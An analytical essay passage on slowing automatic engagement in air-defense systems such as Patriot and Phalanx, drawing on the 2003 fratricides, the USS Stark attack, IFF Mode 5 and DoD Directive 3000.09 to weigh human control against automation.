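One way to slow automatic engagement is to use separate modes for different targets, with automatic fire against ballistic missiles and manual control for aircraft. This barely affects the defense against ballistic missiles, but it slows the defense against cruise missiles, which the Army's later rules group with aircraft. The grouping is reasonable because the two fly alike, but a low-flying cruise missile may be a minute or less from impact when a radar first detects it. Separate modes also rely on correct labels, and both of the jets shot down in 2003 were mislabeled.

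**Safe return corridors** let friendly aircraft fly home along a route where batteries hold fire. A corridor can protect an aircraft whose transponder has failed without the crew's knowledge, as probably happened to the Tornado. A 40 km detour to reach the corridor would add less than three minutes at 250 m/s, although a jet that is damaged or short of fuel might not make it. The greater danger is that an enemy who learns the route can send a missile or drone along it. Planners also have to draw the corridor around the batteries' actual positions, which they had not done for the Tornado's route.

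**No-fire zones** prevent a weapon from shooting in certain directions. The land version of Phalanx uses them to protect friendly aircraft. If the software keeps fire 100 m away on either side of a helicopter that is 1 km from the gun, it blocks a sector about 11 degrees wide, or 3% of the horizon. If the helicopter is 500 m away, the sector is 23 degrees wide, or 6%. Several helicopters landing together could block much more.

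A no-fire zone stops a gun from engaging anything inside it but causes no delay in other directions. A ship's structure creates a similar gap in its gun's coverage, and the missiles that hit the Stark came in close to the edge of that gap. A crew can cover the gap by turning the ship or adding a second gun, while a base has to rely on another gun nearby.

### Buffers that act during the engagement

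Keeping launchers in standby prevents all fire until somebody readies them. In the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, a routine order to get ready removed that protection immediately. The Stark's gun was in standby when it was needed, and its operator was out of the room. Both outcomes depended on when a person moved the weapon out of standby and whether that person knew what would happen next. The later Weapon Safe setting addresses the confusion over orders, but a crew still needs time to release it.

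A **second independent identification** can catch errors that the first source cannot, but the crew has to ask for it and wait for an answer. If that takes 30 seconds, a crew with the five-minute window for an aircraft at long range has plenty of time. The captain of the Mason had only 9 to 15 seconds to decide about a ballistic missile, too little time to wait for the answer.

A second source can also make a needed shot faster. An American radar plane and the Coontz began reporting the approaching Mirage more than an hour before the Stark was hit, and the Coontz described the Mirage's flight as an attack profile. The Stark's own radar picked it up only 11 minutes before impact. If the crew had acted on the outside reports, they would have had more time to question the pilot and prepare their weapons.

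The strictest way to slow engagement is to require approval from a distant commander, as the Air Force did after the second 2003 fratricide. Hawley reports that similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. Such a rule strongly protects friendly aircraft because the Air Force knows where its own planes are, but in Hawley's judgment it took Patriot out of combat.

Mode 5, the newer encrypted IFF, adds the least time. *Mark XIIA IFF*, a 2013 report by the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), describes its "lethal interrogation," which a crew can send just before firing as a last attempt to get a friendly reply. A transponder will answer even in standby. Mode 5 also varies the delay of each reply so that answers from aircraft flying close together do not overlap.

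That last query would help a pilot who had left the transponder in standby. It would not help an aircraft whose transponder had lost power, which British investigators thought most likely on the Tornado. It also would not help an airliner, because Mode 5 is for military aircraft only, and it could not remove a false missile track from a Patriot screen. On the Gettysburg, missing and misattached replies made even friendly aircraft with Mode 5 look unidentified.

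DOT&E's main concern in 2013 was whether equipment from different services and countries would work together, because each U.S. service was developing its own. In a two-week test off the East Coast that June, American and allied aircraft flew 272 of 294 planned sorties, and preliminary results showed no new faults in Mode 5. The test could not cover every ship's software or reveal every fault that would appear years later.

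### What changed after 2003

Hawley had warned the Army about the risks of automation in a 1992 paper, written after Patriot's first combat use in the Gulf War. There were unconfirmed stories of near-fratricides in that war, but the Army was very pleased with Patriot. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. A specialist on the later inquiry told Hawley that his 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in 2003.

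Afterward, the Army accepted that the system could be wrong. It added oversight to the decision to fire, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training and taught soldiers how to question the computer's labels. In his 2017 account, Hawley called these changes useful but insufficient. Training was not much longer, and mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script.

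The Army moved away from automatic fire slowly and only in part. In a letter printed in Armed Forces Journal as *Controlling armed robots* (2011), Hawley wrote that the Army was "backing away (albeit slowly)" from using Patriot in fully automatic mode. The later rules still allowed automatic fire at ballistic and anti-radiation missiles. This fits the short time available to engage ballistic missiles, but it still allows automatic fire at aircraft that the software misclassifies as anti-radiation missiles, as it did the Tornado.

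Practice in 2025 and 2026 is less clear. Public accounts of Patriot's defense of Al Udeid in June 2025 do not establish whether the crews used automatic mode or approved each engagement themselves.

### What Pentagon policy allows

The U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its main policy on weapons of this kind, in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use.

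The 2023 text exempts some defensive weapons from that senior review. The exemption covers local defense of crewed ships and fixed bases against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to counter manually, if an operator supervises the weapon and it targets equipment rather than people. Phalanx fits almost perfectly. A Patriot battery guarding an air base also seems to fit, but one that moves with troops or covers a whole region fits less clearly.

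The exemption spares a program an extra approval but not testing or training, and it doesn't require commanders to use automatic mode. The policy also assumes that an operator can stop a supervised weapon before it does unacceptable damage. That is doubtful for Phalanx, which can fire within two seconds of detecting a target.

Hawley was skeptical of such requirements. By 2017, Patriot had operated for about 20 years under a similar rule, called "positive human control," that nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials said the system met the rule even if that meant little more than "having a warm body" at the console. A policy that required evidence of what operators could stop, and how quickly, would be harder to satisfy just by putting someone at the console.

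### The "dangerous middle ground"

Hawley warned that systems like Patriot occupy a "dangerous middle ground" between manual control and reliable automation. The software isn't reliable enough to work alone, so a person has to step in when it fails. But people are bad at watching a machine for hours and then taking over in seconds.

Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* illustrates this with the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people. After the airspeed indicators froze, the autopilot disengaged and left the flying to a surprised crew, who stalled the aircraft. Igor Cherepinsky, who ran an automated helicopter project, told Breaking Defense that when designers don't know how to solve a problem, they hand control back to a human, even if that person has no chance of success.

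If Hawley is right, a partial measure can make matters worse. Adding a consent button to an automatic weapon may move it further into the middle ground between manual and automatic control, because the operator must decide whether to consent without the time or information to do so properly. Commanders may also relax other precautions because a person seems to be in charge.

But Patriot can't rely on either fully manual control or unsupervised automation. Hawley accepts that manual control is too slow against ballistic missiles, and the automation isn't reliable enough to be left alone around friendly aircraft. He supports highly automated defense against a saturation attack and warns that operators who trust the machine too little can also cause a failure. He recommends training crews on difficult cases and having them learn from experience when to trust the system. This takes years, and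 an army may have to fight before its crews are ready.

The Stark case also weakens the idea that danger is greatest at intermediate levels of automation. The ship's gun was not in automatic mode, so the crew had to notice the threat and act. They were inattentive anyway, partly because they assumed that the radar plane was monitoring the airspace. Manual control also requires vigilance, which a quiet watch can reduce just as automation does.

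Hawley's warning is most useful for choosing among partial measures. People decide on corridors, firing arcs and separate modes hours ahead, when they can still discuss them and correct mistakes. Standby settings and last-second consent require an operator to do the hardest task when there is the least time. A commander may still need them, particularly when most of the aircraft nearby are friendly. But if a weapon stays in a slower mode until an attack begins, somebody has to be there to switch it over. On the Stark, the sailor who should have been at the gun's controls had left 19 minutes before the first missile hit.
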